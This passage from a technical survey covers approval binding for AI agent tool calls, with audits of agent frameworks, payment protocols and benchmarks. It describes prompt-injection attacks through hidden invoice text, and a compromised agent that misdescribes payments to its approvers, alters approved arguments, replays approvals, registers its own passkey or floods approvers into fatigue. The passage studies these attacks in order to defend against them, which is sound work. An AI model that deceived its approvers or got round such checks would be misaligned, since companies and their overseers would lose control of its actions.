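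Much of the missing evidence was in the text the model had read. When another model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Asking for quotations that support every part of a claim also helped most models. A model judged support in this study, and its verdicts agreed closely with two human annotators' verdicts. A fully supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is outdated, and a claim with a poor quotation can be correct.

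A passage can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on this problem by replacing the cited page of a legal case with another page from the same case. GPT-5 detected 55.5% of these errors. Among the errors it missed in examples with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A program should therefore check first whether the quotation appears on the cited page and leave only the remaining cases to a model.

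When a citation fails the support check, the system doesn't have to discard the whole answer. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with the extracted text and an image of the page it cites. If the page supports the claim, the system keeps the citation. If the evidence is on a nearby page, it corrects the citation, and otherwise it removes the claim. On 928 test citations, many with deliberate errors, this raised the share of correct citations from 34% to between 87% and 90%, and kept over 90% of the correct claims.

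### Which passages influenced the answer?

A citation rule checks the references a model writes but doesn't record how the model reached its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can instead answer from what it learned in training and then add a suitable citation.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage. They gave the model five passages and a question, copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited for that claim, and asked again. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

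The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia and in 3% on one based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers showed no clear improvement. The base model is old and small, so these rates may not apply to current models. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the added words were in the new passage, so the model may simply have followed its instruction to cite the passages provided.

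Uncited material can influence an answer too. In an example from Sun and colleagues, GlucoAgent ran 12 programs and cited seven, but the results of the other five were also in its context. Similarly, hidden text in a supplier's invoice could lead the accounts agent to recommend a payment, and every citation would still pass if the agent cited only `H12`.

An investigator therefore needs a log of everything in the context, including the invoice and any passages that the answer doesn't cite. They can then remove one item and run the agent again to test whether that item affected the answer. They should run the agent several times both with and without the item, because a model's answers can vary even when the input is the same.

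## Does the approver see what the digest covers?

Nobody can tell from a digest what a payment will do, so the employee decides based on the text on the approval screen. The approval protects the company only if that text describes the call that the gateway hashed.

### When the agent writes the description

Suppose the accounts agent proposes a payment of 2,000 euros, but the approval screen displays the agent's own summary, "Pay V-17's invoice for 20 euros". If the employee approves, the digests match and the company pays 2,000 euros. A signature from the employee's phone wouldn't help, because it would cover the digest of the 2,000-euro payment.

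A web page can mislead an approver in the same way. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a web browser. In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" submitted a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger, and a confirmation that repeated the label asked the user to approve saving a draft. Their alternative reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to send and displays them in a part of the browser that the page can't change.

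Irshad and colleagues used a script as the approver. Attacks succeeded in 72% of trials when the confirmation repeated the page's label, compared with 78% with no confirmation. None succeeded with the new card. The script refused every action the card flagged as risky, so this result doesn't measure how often a person would refuse.

### What the display has to do

Let *c* be the canonical form of a call and *R*(*c*) what the approver sees. Trusted code must compute *R*(*c*) from the same *c* that it hashes, and different calls must produce different displays:

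*R*(*c*) ≠ *R*(*c′*) whenever *c* ≠ *c′*.

Kodathala and colleagues call this trusted rendering. They allow one exception, a region for the agent's own explanation, provided the display labels it as untrusted.

The second condition fails if the screen omits an argument, or if it shows a supplier's name without its number and two suppliers share that name. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display with only the payee and amount, using a simulated approver that read the main fields and sometimes missed a difference. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card, because the shorter display hid details such as an email's body or an extra recipient.

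Even if both conditions hold, the approver may miss a look-alike, such as `V-l7` with a lower-case L in place of `V-17`.

### Agent Step-Up's card

Agent Step-Up, which Kodathala and colleagues described in October 2026, builds its card from the call descriptor, the normalised request that the gateway hashes. The descriptor never includes the agent's explanation. The gateway sends the card straight to the user's phone, so the agent can't edit it on the way.

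The card follows six rules:

| Problem | What the card does |
|---|---|
| Two different values look the same, such as the setting `true` and the text `"true"` | Shows each value's type and puts text in quotation marks |
| Invisible characters push part of an argument off the screen | Replaces them with a visible count and shortens long values, with a warning and a button to expand them |
| The agent names an argument "Target" to imitate one of the card's own labels | Lists arguments separately and puts `arg.` before each name |
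| A second recipient sits in a field such as blind copy | Names every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title |
| A command contains a program written inside it | Flags the command |
| The agent's explanation is false | Keeps the explanation closed until the user opens it, and labels it untrusted |

For the 2,000-euro payment, the title would name `"V-17"` and `pay_invoice`, and the argument list would show the true amount whatever the agent had written. An automated test checks that calls with different digests produce different cards. The formal proof of the system assumes this property.

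### The signature and the grant for similar calls

If the user approves, the phone's passkey signs the challenge

*q* = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest})).

The tag is a fixed string that identifies this kind of approval. The grant digest is empty unless the user also ticks "allow similar". The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key. It also checks that the signature came through the expected website and that the phone verified its user.

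Ticking "allow similar" creates a grant, a limited permission for later calls. The gateway writes the grant from the approved call, and the agent can't set its terms. The amount may vary up to a cap and some free text may vary up to a maximum length, but every other argument, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, must keep its approved value. The grant also limits the number of uses and the total amount, and it expires. It covers one tool in one session, so a grant for V-17's May invoice wouldn't cover the June invoice in a new session.

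Some evidence suggests that people use limited permissions when a system offers them. Thirteen of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a system designed to offer them.

A grant also makes a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tried to reach a new recipient by using a grant for status emails. For the approver who read the main fields, offering grants reduced attack success from 20% to zero. For an approver who sometimes approved without reading, offering grants raised it from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later calls.

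### Three assumptions behind the proof

The Tamarin proof that the executed call is the approved one holds however many sessions the agent opens, but it needs three assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues removed each in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time:

| Assumption | What can happen without it | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides from the card's trusted fields, not the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, and the user approves a call that pays 500 to an attacker | The guarantee that the user agreed to the executed call |
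| Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls | The same guarantee, the limits on grants, and the proof that the user's phone signed the call |
| The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | The page shows one card and asks the phone to sign for another | The guarantee that the user agreed to the executed call, and the signature's value as evidence of consent |

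The third assumption is necessary because a phone doesn't display the challenge it signs. A dishonest page can therefore show the user one payment while the phone signs the digest of another. The signature still proves that the phone signed that digest, but not which payment the user saw.

The first assumption depends on how people read, which Tamarin can't check. Software can enforce the second, and Agent Step-Up does so by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register a first passkey. The third depends on keeping the gateway secure.

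### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model read the user's request and one proposed action, then approved or refused it. The set contained 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones, and the models made 6,120 decisions in total.

| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions refused | 0.30 | 0.98 |
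| Share of harmless actions refused | 0 | 0.16 |

Every model improved. The weakest refused 13% of harmful actions from the description, and no model refused fewer than 90% from the card.

In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent also blind-copied someone else. The agent's description left out the blind copy. In the first run, all 15 models approved the description, which gave them no sign of the problem, and all 15 refused the card.

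The card helped less when the harmful value looked plausible. The models refused 88% of visible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They refused 96% of look-alike web addresses even without the card, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address.

Placeholder text in the test materials caused most of the false refusals. Kodathala and colleagues had put it in the bodies of messages and files to avoid using real content. The card displayed this text, and 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards were on the grounds that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the requested report. Without those 88, the false refusal rate would be about 0.02. The placeholders can't explain the improvement on harmful actions, because the rate of correct refusals would still be 0.92 if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss.

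### When the approver believes the agent

Kodathala and colleagues also replayed 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. Each pair combined a user's task with an attacker's. The agent described the step the user expected while requesting the attacker's action. Two simulated approvers then judged the requests:

| Simulated approver | Attack success with the agent's description | With the trusted card | With the trusted card and no explanation |
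|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the display with the user's task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's words whenever they appear | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The first approver checks the whole card against a correct version from the test program, so it does better than any person could. Its remaining failures were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The trusted card did not help the second approver as long as the agent's explanation was on the screen.

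The 15 language models behaved more like the first approver. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. People may be easier to mislead. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

The safest choice is to leave the explanation off the card. Similarly, the automated approver described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sees the user's messages and the tool calls but none of the agent's own text, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. Including the agent's text and the tools' output made the approver worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

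In Kodathala and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the separate phone did not work measurably better than a trusted card on the agent's own computer, because no test compromised that computer's display. The phone is worth using if an attacker might control the display, or if the company needs a signature that an outsider can verify.

### How people respond to fuller cards

The Agent Step-Up study had no human subjects, so it didn't measure how often a person would catch a bad payment. Other studies have tested people, though not with this card.

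In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests on one of four screens. Half of the requests were harmful.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
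| With the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Showing the exact arguments helped only a little, partly because two-thirds of the harmful requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asked to send that file to the auditor. A card built from this call would correctly show an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the approver also needs to know where the file's contents came from.

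The fullest screens took about twice as long to read as the short description, and participants found them more demanding. Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Still, the study suggests that stating the consequence is at least as useful as listing more facts, and it takes no longer to read.

People also approve actions that go beyond the assigned task when they understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, showed 34 people an accurate, plain-language prompt for every action, and they approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these approvals, since 88% accepted an unrequested call to confirm a flight but only 21% accepted a public post about the user's travels. Some participants probably welcomed the extra help.

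Repeated prompts are a bigger worry. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts. But the prompts displayed the dangerous text, so an accurate card alone would not have fixed this.

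Asking less often helps only if the system still asks about the right actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action and 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changed with how quickly the approver was assumed to tire, so the figures don't show how often a system should ask.

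An attacker can also cause fatigue by having the agent submit many requests. Agent Step-Up allows one pending card per session, merges identical retries and locks out a requester after three refusals. In simulations, these limits cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 45–60%, which is still far too high for payments.

It makes sense for the accounts department to have a model check every card, and to ask an employee about new payees, large amounts and any payment the model flags as doubtful. The employee's card should show the payee, bank account and amount first. Asking about fewer payments gives the employee more time to read each card, but the model will sometimes miss a bad payment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where its coding agent had overstepped, the automated approver missed 17%.

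## Which frameworks and protocols bind approvals today?

Most developers use the approval feature of an agent framework instead of building a gateway from scratch. An agent framework is a software library that runs the loop of model responses and tool calls. Its approval feature pauses the agent before a chosen tool runs and resumes it once someone approves. If the accounts agent pauses on a payment of 20 euros, the company needs to know whether the framework could resume with a payment of 2,000 euros.

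### An audit of ten agent runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of the approval features in ten agent runtimes. They wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and ran it in isolation, with a scripted stand-in for the language model so that the results didn't depend on a model's output. The tenth, the personal agent OpenClaw (version 2026.10.3), can't run without a model, so they only read its released code. They also wrote manual test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run them.

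The audit tests binding by checking whether either of two parties can change a call between approval and execution: anyone who can call the function that resumes a paused run, and anyone who can write to the store where the runtime keeps that run. A runtime passes if neither can, gets a partial result if only the second can, and fails if the first can. Edits by the approver don't count against a runtime, because the feature is meant to allow them.

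Eight approval mechanisms could be measured this way. Three passed, one was partial and four failed:

| Mechanism | Version | What happens to the arguments after approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | The SDK rejects a resumed run if they differ | Pass |
| AutoGen AgentChat, approval of code | 0.7.5 | AutoGen runs exactly the approved code | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | They stay on the tool's server | Pass |
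| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Someone with write access to the session store can change them | Partial |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | LangGraph uses whatever is in the saved state on resuming | Fail |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Agno does the same | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Pydantic AI uses the message history that the caller supplies | Fail |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | 1.15.27 | Code that runs after the approval can still change them | Fail, with low severity |

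The audit does not report whether the general human-input features in CrewAI and AutoGen bind approvals, and smolagents (1.26.0) has no approval feature.

The OpenAI Agents SDK passes because it ties each call's identifier to one canonical payload. When a run resumes, the SDK compares the arguments with that payload. If the runtime restores the accounts agent's call with the same identifier but an amount of 2,000, the SDK rejects the call.

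A framework that passes still offers much less protection than SecureClaw aims for. These frameworks run their approval code in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who controls that process can reach it too. Kodathala and colleagues treat this as a failure by construction and exclude it from their counts. The OpenAI check helps against a tampered saved state or a bug in restoring a run, but it can't replace an executor that holds the credentials outside the agent's process.

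A mechanism can also bind an approval to a call without limiting it to one use. Five mechanisms (OpenAI's, LangGraph's, Google's, Agno's and Pydantic AI's) store the record of a used approval in the run's saved state, so restoring an earlier state lets the approved call run again. The OpenAI Agents SDK would therefore stop the 2,000-euro payment but could make the 20-euro payment twice. The approval gates in CrewAI and AutoGen avoid this by requiring a new approval for every call.

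According to the paper, none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. They store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's state, so if an employee denies having approved a payment, the company has only its own database entry to show. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited the number of pending requests. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, one model response could raise 20 requests.

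The results describe each framework's default behaviour in the listed versions. A team can close several of the gaps by storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a run. All the frameworks are under active development, so a team should repeat the public tests on the version it plans to use.

Researchers have found released products that ran a changed call under an earlier approval. Published research had listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected, but the audit found the same failure in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Version 3.0.10 also ran an approved call again when it was resubmitted, a separate fault that 3.1.3 had fixed.

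### Vendor settings and signed approvals

Many commercial products let administrators decide when an agent must ask for approval. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three modes for each tool: always allow, always ask and always deny. Microsoft planned a similar setting for September 2026 in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. A person can approve a call, deny it, or approve for the session. Approving for the session covers more than one exact call, and neither product's description of its settings mentions a digest of the arguments.

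Vercel's AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit that the audit didn't cover, has an optional signature for approvals. It needs one because, in its usual chat setup, the server rebuilds the conversation on each request from the messages that the user's browser sends, so the browser supplies both the tool call and the record of its approval. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* warns that, without further protection, a client could present an approval that the server never requested.

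If the developer sets a secret key, the server signs each approval request with an HMAC over the tool's name, the call identifier and the arguments. When the approval comes back, the server verifies the HMAC and refuses the call if any of the three has changed or the signature is missing. Without the key, approvals are unsigned. The feature is still marked experimental.

The SDK also checks the arguments against the tool's schema and applies the approval policy again before running the tool. If the company has since lowered the payment limit, a denial under the current policy stops the payment even if the signature is valid.

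Some tools change their input while checking it, for example by removing a field. The SDK keeps the original input, repeats the change when the run continues, and confirms that the result matches what the person approved. It never swaps in a different value. Keeping the original input reduces privacy, since a field that the tool removes stays in the saved approval data.

The documented signature doesn't include an expiry time or a policy version. The documentation also doesn't describe a store of used approvals, so a developer handling payments would have to add one. Every server that might handle the reply needs the same key, and because the key is shared, the signature proves nothing to an outside auditor. The approval feature doesn't apply to tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, or to the tools of subagents (agents that another agent starts).

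### The Agent Payments Protocol

Payments between companies need evidence that more than one of them can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, signed credentials that an agent presents when it buys something. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open and a closed stage. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent will make while the user is away, and a closed one covers a specific checkout.

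Suppose the accounts agent orders printer paper for 20 euros. Under AP2, the purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains the details of the order, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent assembles the contents of the two mandates.
3. The agent uses a trusted surface, a display outside its control, to get them signed.
4. The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate and accepts or rejects it.

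The closed Checkout Mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so if the agent presents the mandate with a different checkout, such as one for 2,000 euros, the hashes won't match. The Payment Mandate also commits to this hash, so the agent can't use that mandate for another order.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, builds on these mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature. The shopping platform then signs all of it, so its signature also covers the merchant's. Neither party can later claim to have agreed to different terms.

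UCP requires JCS for mandates but not for ordinary requests. The receiver of an ordinary request verifies it immediately over the same connection, so the sender can sign the raw bytes. A mandate may pass through several companies' systems before someone verifies it, and any of them could change the JSON's bytes without changing its content.

Two identical orders raise the same problem as the May and June payments to V-17. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (the edition for AP2 version 0.2) explains that the link between payment and checkout depends on the signed bytes being unpredictable in each session. UCP gives every checkout a unique identifier, so two orders for the same paper at the same price have different hashes.

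Kodathala and colleagues tested version 0.2.0 of Google's reference code, and its mandate checks rejected every attempt to change the amount, payee or currency. The amount is a single whole number, and the code matches payees by identifier, not name. Two weaknesses remained outside the signed mandate. The sample approval card showed only the payee's name, which two merchants can share. A budget for several purchases was also enforced only if the developer stored the running total. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget would both pass, even if together they exceeded it.

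According to AP2's overview, the first version covers payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, while bank transfers are on the roadmap. In the accounts department, the agent could use a mandate to buy paper but not yet to pay V-17's invoice by transfer.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's design covers tool calls of any kind. Microsoft (2026) introduced its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April, with approval workflows that can require several people to agree. The toolkit's developers accepted the design for binding approvals on 11 June 2026 in ADR 0030, an architecture decision record (a document that explains a design choice).

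As Kodathala and colleagues describe ADR 0030, the toolkit computes a digest of the whole action in its JCS form and uses up the approval when the action runs. If validation fails, nothing runs. A language model may advise, but its output can't count as the human approval. The toolkit records each decision in a hash-chained log, where every entry contains the digest of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain after it.

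In tests that ran the toolkit's code, it was the strongest design not built by the testers. It refused actions whose arguments had changed since approval. Adding a recipient changed the digest, and each approval worked only once. Its number format differs from JCS, but that fault causes refusals, not altered payments.

The design leaves whoever installs the toolkit to show the action to the approver and to limit requests. The toolkit allowed 50 pending requests in the test. ADR 0030 also doesn't include a signature by the approver, so an auditor has to trust whoever operates the log. An operator who controls every copy could rewrite an entry and recompute the chain after it.

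### What MCP elicitation binds

The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool's server get information from the user while it handles a request. The protocol defines elicitation as a way to collect input, though a payments server could use it to show a prompt that looks like an approval, such as "Pay this invoice?"

The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), has two modes for getting input from the user. In form mode, the client (the application that connects the agent to the server) shows the user a form and returns the answer. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page, and the interaction there doesn't pass through the client. Servers must use URL mode, not form mode, to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. The specification leaves the design of the interaction to developers.

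The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) changes how servers send elicitation requests. A server that needs input now returns a result that indicates this and contains the request. Clients declare which elicitation modes they support, and a client that declares elicitation without naming a mode supports only forms. These changes don't tie the user's answer to a digest of a call.

In Kodathala and colleagues' test of the Python SDK, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms. Both payments ran after the user accepted. The server wrote the question on the form, and the SDK passed it on unchanged.

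The SDK passed the audit because the arguments never left the server, so nobody could change them while the call waited. It failed the form test because the user's answer didn't refer to those arguments. An honest payments server could fix this by writing the form from the call it is about to run. If the company doesn't trust the server, it needs its own gateway to prepare the form.

URL mode is a better starting point for payments because the company can serve a trusted card at the address. The company would still have to add the digest, the approval record and the check at the executor. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, adopted both modes in July 2026. Its *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) also lists separate scopes for a session, a tool call and a request. A tool-call scope links a question to a call, but not necessarily to the call's arguments.

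### Internet-Drafts on tool calls

Two Internet-Drafts from August 2026 propose a common check for tool calls in the Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP formats. Both are individual submissions by Sangam Das, an independent inventor, and neither is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

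*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) describes the general design. A proposed call has no effect until trusted code issues a single-use authority for it and the executor verifies that authority. The call's record contains a digest of the canonical arguments, along with the tool, destination, purpose, policy and revocation epochs, and the executor that may run it. It also contains the number of agents the task has passed through and the source of the instruction, such as the user or a retrieved document. The authority carries a digest of this whole record, so an authority for a refund of 12.00 can't cover one of 1,200.00, and raising the revocation epoch cancels the authority.

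Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, applies the design to existing software through a function called `enforce()`, which the host has to call before running any tool. The host is the application that runs the agent's loop. The function must:

1. hash the arguments that are about to run, using the same canonical form as the recorded digest;
2. refuse the call if the digests differ;
3. refuse it if the authority is missing, expired, used or meant for another executor;
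4. mark the authority as used before allowing the call;
5. never allow a call after a timeout, or when it can't be sure of the current epoch.

If the model's output arrives in pieces, the host must also wait for the complete call. It must check parallel calls separately, so that approving a search doesn't also approve a payment in the same response. For MCP, the check belongs in the client, where a single check covers every server, and the record must identify the server. When an agent fills in a web form, the digest must cover the form's values, not the model's description of them.

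Das also requires the host to block every other way to produce the same effect. If a vendor runs a tool internally and offers no place to insert the check, the company can't claim the protection for that tool. Das estimates that the check would add at most a few milliseconds to a call, compared with 200 to 2,000 milliseconds for the model's response, but reports no measurements.

The sample Python code in *tool_use Is Not invoke()* is weaker than the general design. It builds the call's record from the model's latest output and then compares the digest in that record with the same output, so the two always match, even if the amount has changed since the approval. The code then looks up the authority by identifier but doesn't compare the authority's digest with the record's. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* makes that comparison, so it is the better version for developers to follow.

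Recording the source of an instruction would also be hard. Das recommends denying or escalating a financial call if its instruction may have come from retrieved text. But the accounts agent proposes a payment both because the user asked it to process invoices and because an invoice states an amount. The host can't easily tell which of these led the model to choose a particular argument for the call. A cautious host would label every invoice payment as influenced by retrieved text and send it to a person, which would remove most of the label's benefit.

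The drafts also include a patent note that is relevant to any company thinking of building on them. In it, Das discloses that related ideas appear in international patent application WO 2026/150382.

Neither draft requires a signature from the person who approved the call. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft by a different author, specifies a receipt that the approver signs after their device has verified them, and that others can check without relying on the company or its agent software. An auditor could use such a receipt to confirm who approved the payment to V-17, which none of the ten audited runtimes makes possible. This draft is also an individual proposal, so if a company adopts it now, few other organisations may have software that can read its receipts.

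## How much protection has been measured, and what does a matching digest leave unproved?

Binding an approval to an exact call prevents anyone from using it for a different call. Kodathala and colleagues tested this by running a scripted, fully compromised agent against nine approval designs. A simulated person answered the approval requests. A mock ledger recorded which actions took effect, so false reports from the agent couldn't change the score.

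In four of the attacks, the agent misused an approval that the person had already given:

- It changed the arguments of the approved call.
- It reused an approval to make an 80-dollar payment twice.
- It changed where a symbolic link in an approved path led.
- It used a standing permission for status emails to write to a new recipient.

When the approval covered only the run or session, all four attacks succeeded in every trial. None succeeded against Agent Step-Up. One-time codes didn't help against changed arguments or links.

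### Why the results are all or nothing

These results follow from the design. An executor that compares digests refuses any call whose canonical form has changed, while one that doesn't compare them has no basis for refusing it. Repeating the test would give the same results, so the 100% and 0% are not statistical estimates.

The tests can still find coding mistakes, but only for the changes someone thought to try. If the canonical form leaves out a field, as Agent Step-Up's reduced web addresses leave out the query string, an attack that changes only that field could succeed every time.

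The standing permission is a partial exception, because its result also depends on how carefully the simulated person reads each request.

Leong reports a similar result for authenticated records in an agent's memory, where the monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, as its rules require.

Binding didn't make the agent less useful in Kodathala and colleagues' tests. Every bound design completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task. But the simulated approvers never refused a harmless action, and real people sometimes would.

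### SecureClaw's benchmark results

Ma and Schmid used three benchmarks to test a complete system, which included a policy engine and controls on what the model can read. AgentDojo has 629 attacked cases and 97 harmless tasks. Agent Security Bench has 2,000 attacked cases that cover five styles of injected prompt. AgentLeak tests whether multi-agent systems disclose private data, and its main test has 496 attacked cases.

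All the main runs used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Ma and Schmid ran the other defences with the same model, tasks and scoring. Faramesh is the closest comparison, because its executor also accepts only an approval for the exact canonical action.

| Measure | No defence | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 31.48% | 22.89% | 0.64% |
| AgentDojo: user's task completed despite the attack | 47.22% | 47.69% | 56.60% |
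| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 70.10% | 60.82% | 60.82% |
| Agent Security Bench: successful attacks | 91.65% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench: user's task completed despite the attack | 0.85% | 3.70% | 88.90% |
| AgentLeak: attacked cases with a leak | 93.95% | 93.95% | 3.23% |

SecureClaw stopped nearly all the attacks, but it completed only 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 68 without a defence. Ma and Schmid attribute the loss partly to policies that can't describe people, objects and stages of a task precisely enough. The loss would have been larger if SecureClaw had refused actions without suggesting a safe next step. In a sample of 50 cases from Agent Security Bench, these suggestions raised task completion from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

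The AgentDojo figures come from an older model, so they are a poor guide to current agents. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling how agents use information, leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because the strongest models already resist the benchmark's injection templates without a defence. The benchmark can't measure what a defence adds if no attack succeeds without one.

Ma and Schmid reran all 2,000 Agent Security Bench cases with four more models, and again no attack succeeded with SecureClaw in place. Without it, attacks succeeded in 64.6% of cases with GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. With it, these two models completed about 84% of the users' tasks. The figures are better evidence for SecureClaw than the AgentDojo result because attacks on both newer models often succeeded without it, although the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence.

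### How much of the improvement came from binding?

The benchmark attacks mostly test parts of SecureClaw other than the digest check. An injected instruction changes the call before the gateway hashes it, so the digests still match and it is up to the policy engine to refuse the call.

Results from the other defences support this reading. Faramesh also binds each decision to a call, but it prevented only about a quarter of the AgentDojo attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The policies, which Ma and Schmid supplied for the test, may explain part of the gap. DRIFT, a defence that applies its rules inside the agent's runtime, reduced the attack success rate to 2.38% on AgentDojo, but the rate was still 87.75% on Agent Security Bench.

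The benchmarks also provide little evidence about human approval. The test program could supply a user's confirmation automatically, but the policy engine made every decision without one in the main run on Agent Security Bench and in a separate rerun of AgentDojo.

Ma and Schmid did separate binding from their control on reading. Instead of private data, SecureClaw's gateway gives the model a reference with a short summary. Ma and Schmid switched this control and the executor's check on and off in 24 attacked cases from AgentLeak:

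| Controls switched on | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Executor's check and references | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| References only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Executor's check only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

References prevented the leaks, and the executor's check made no clear difference. The sample is too small to estimate the rates well, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can leak a secret it has read without calling a tool that needs approval.

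The executor's check matters when an attacker tampers with the call or its approval. In the payment test, it also rejected a forged approval and a replay, both of which went through with the check off. Ma and Schmid didn't compare results with the check on and off in AgentDojo or Agent Security Bench, so their results don't show how much binding contributed there.

### Overheads

Agent Step-Up adds very little computing time. On a laptop, it took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. Evaluating the policy took 36 microseconds. These figures exclude network delays and the time the person takes to decide.

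The only figures for Faramesh come from its makers. Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, reports a median decision time of 2.24 milliseconds on one workstation with 256 policies, with 95% of decisions taking less than 9.61 milliseconds.

SecureClaw's policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average, or 149 milliseconds in an optional version that splits the check between two servers for privacy. Ma and Schmid compare these times with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a model's response. The number of approval prompts matters much more to the accounts department than the speed of the hash function.

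### Valid signatures on injected calls

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, explains why authentication can't detect a call that injected text has shaped. The thesis describes AttestMCP, a defence for the Model Context Protocol that signs each tool call with a shared key:

*σ* = HMAC(*k*, session ‖ tool ‖ H(arguments))

The server rejects a call if anyone without the key has forged or altered it. But suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text that leads the accounts agent to propose a payment of 40 euros to V-17. The agent sends this call through the trusted client, which signs it like any other. The signature is valid because the call came from the agent and nobody has altered it since.

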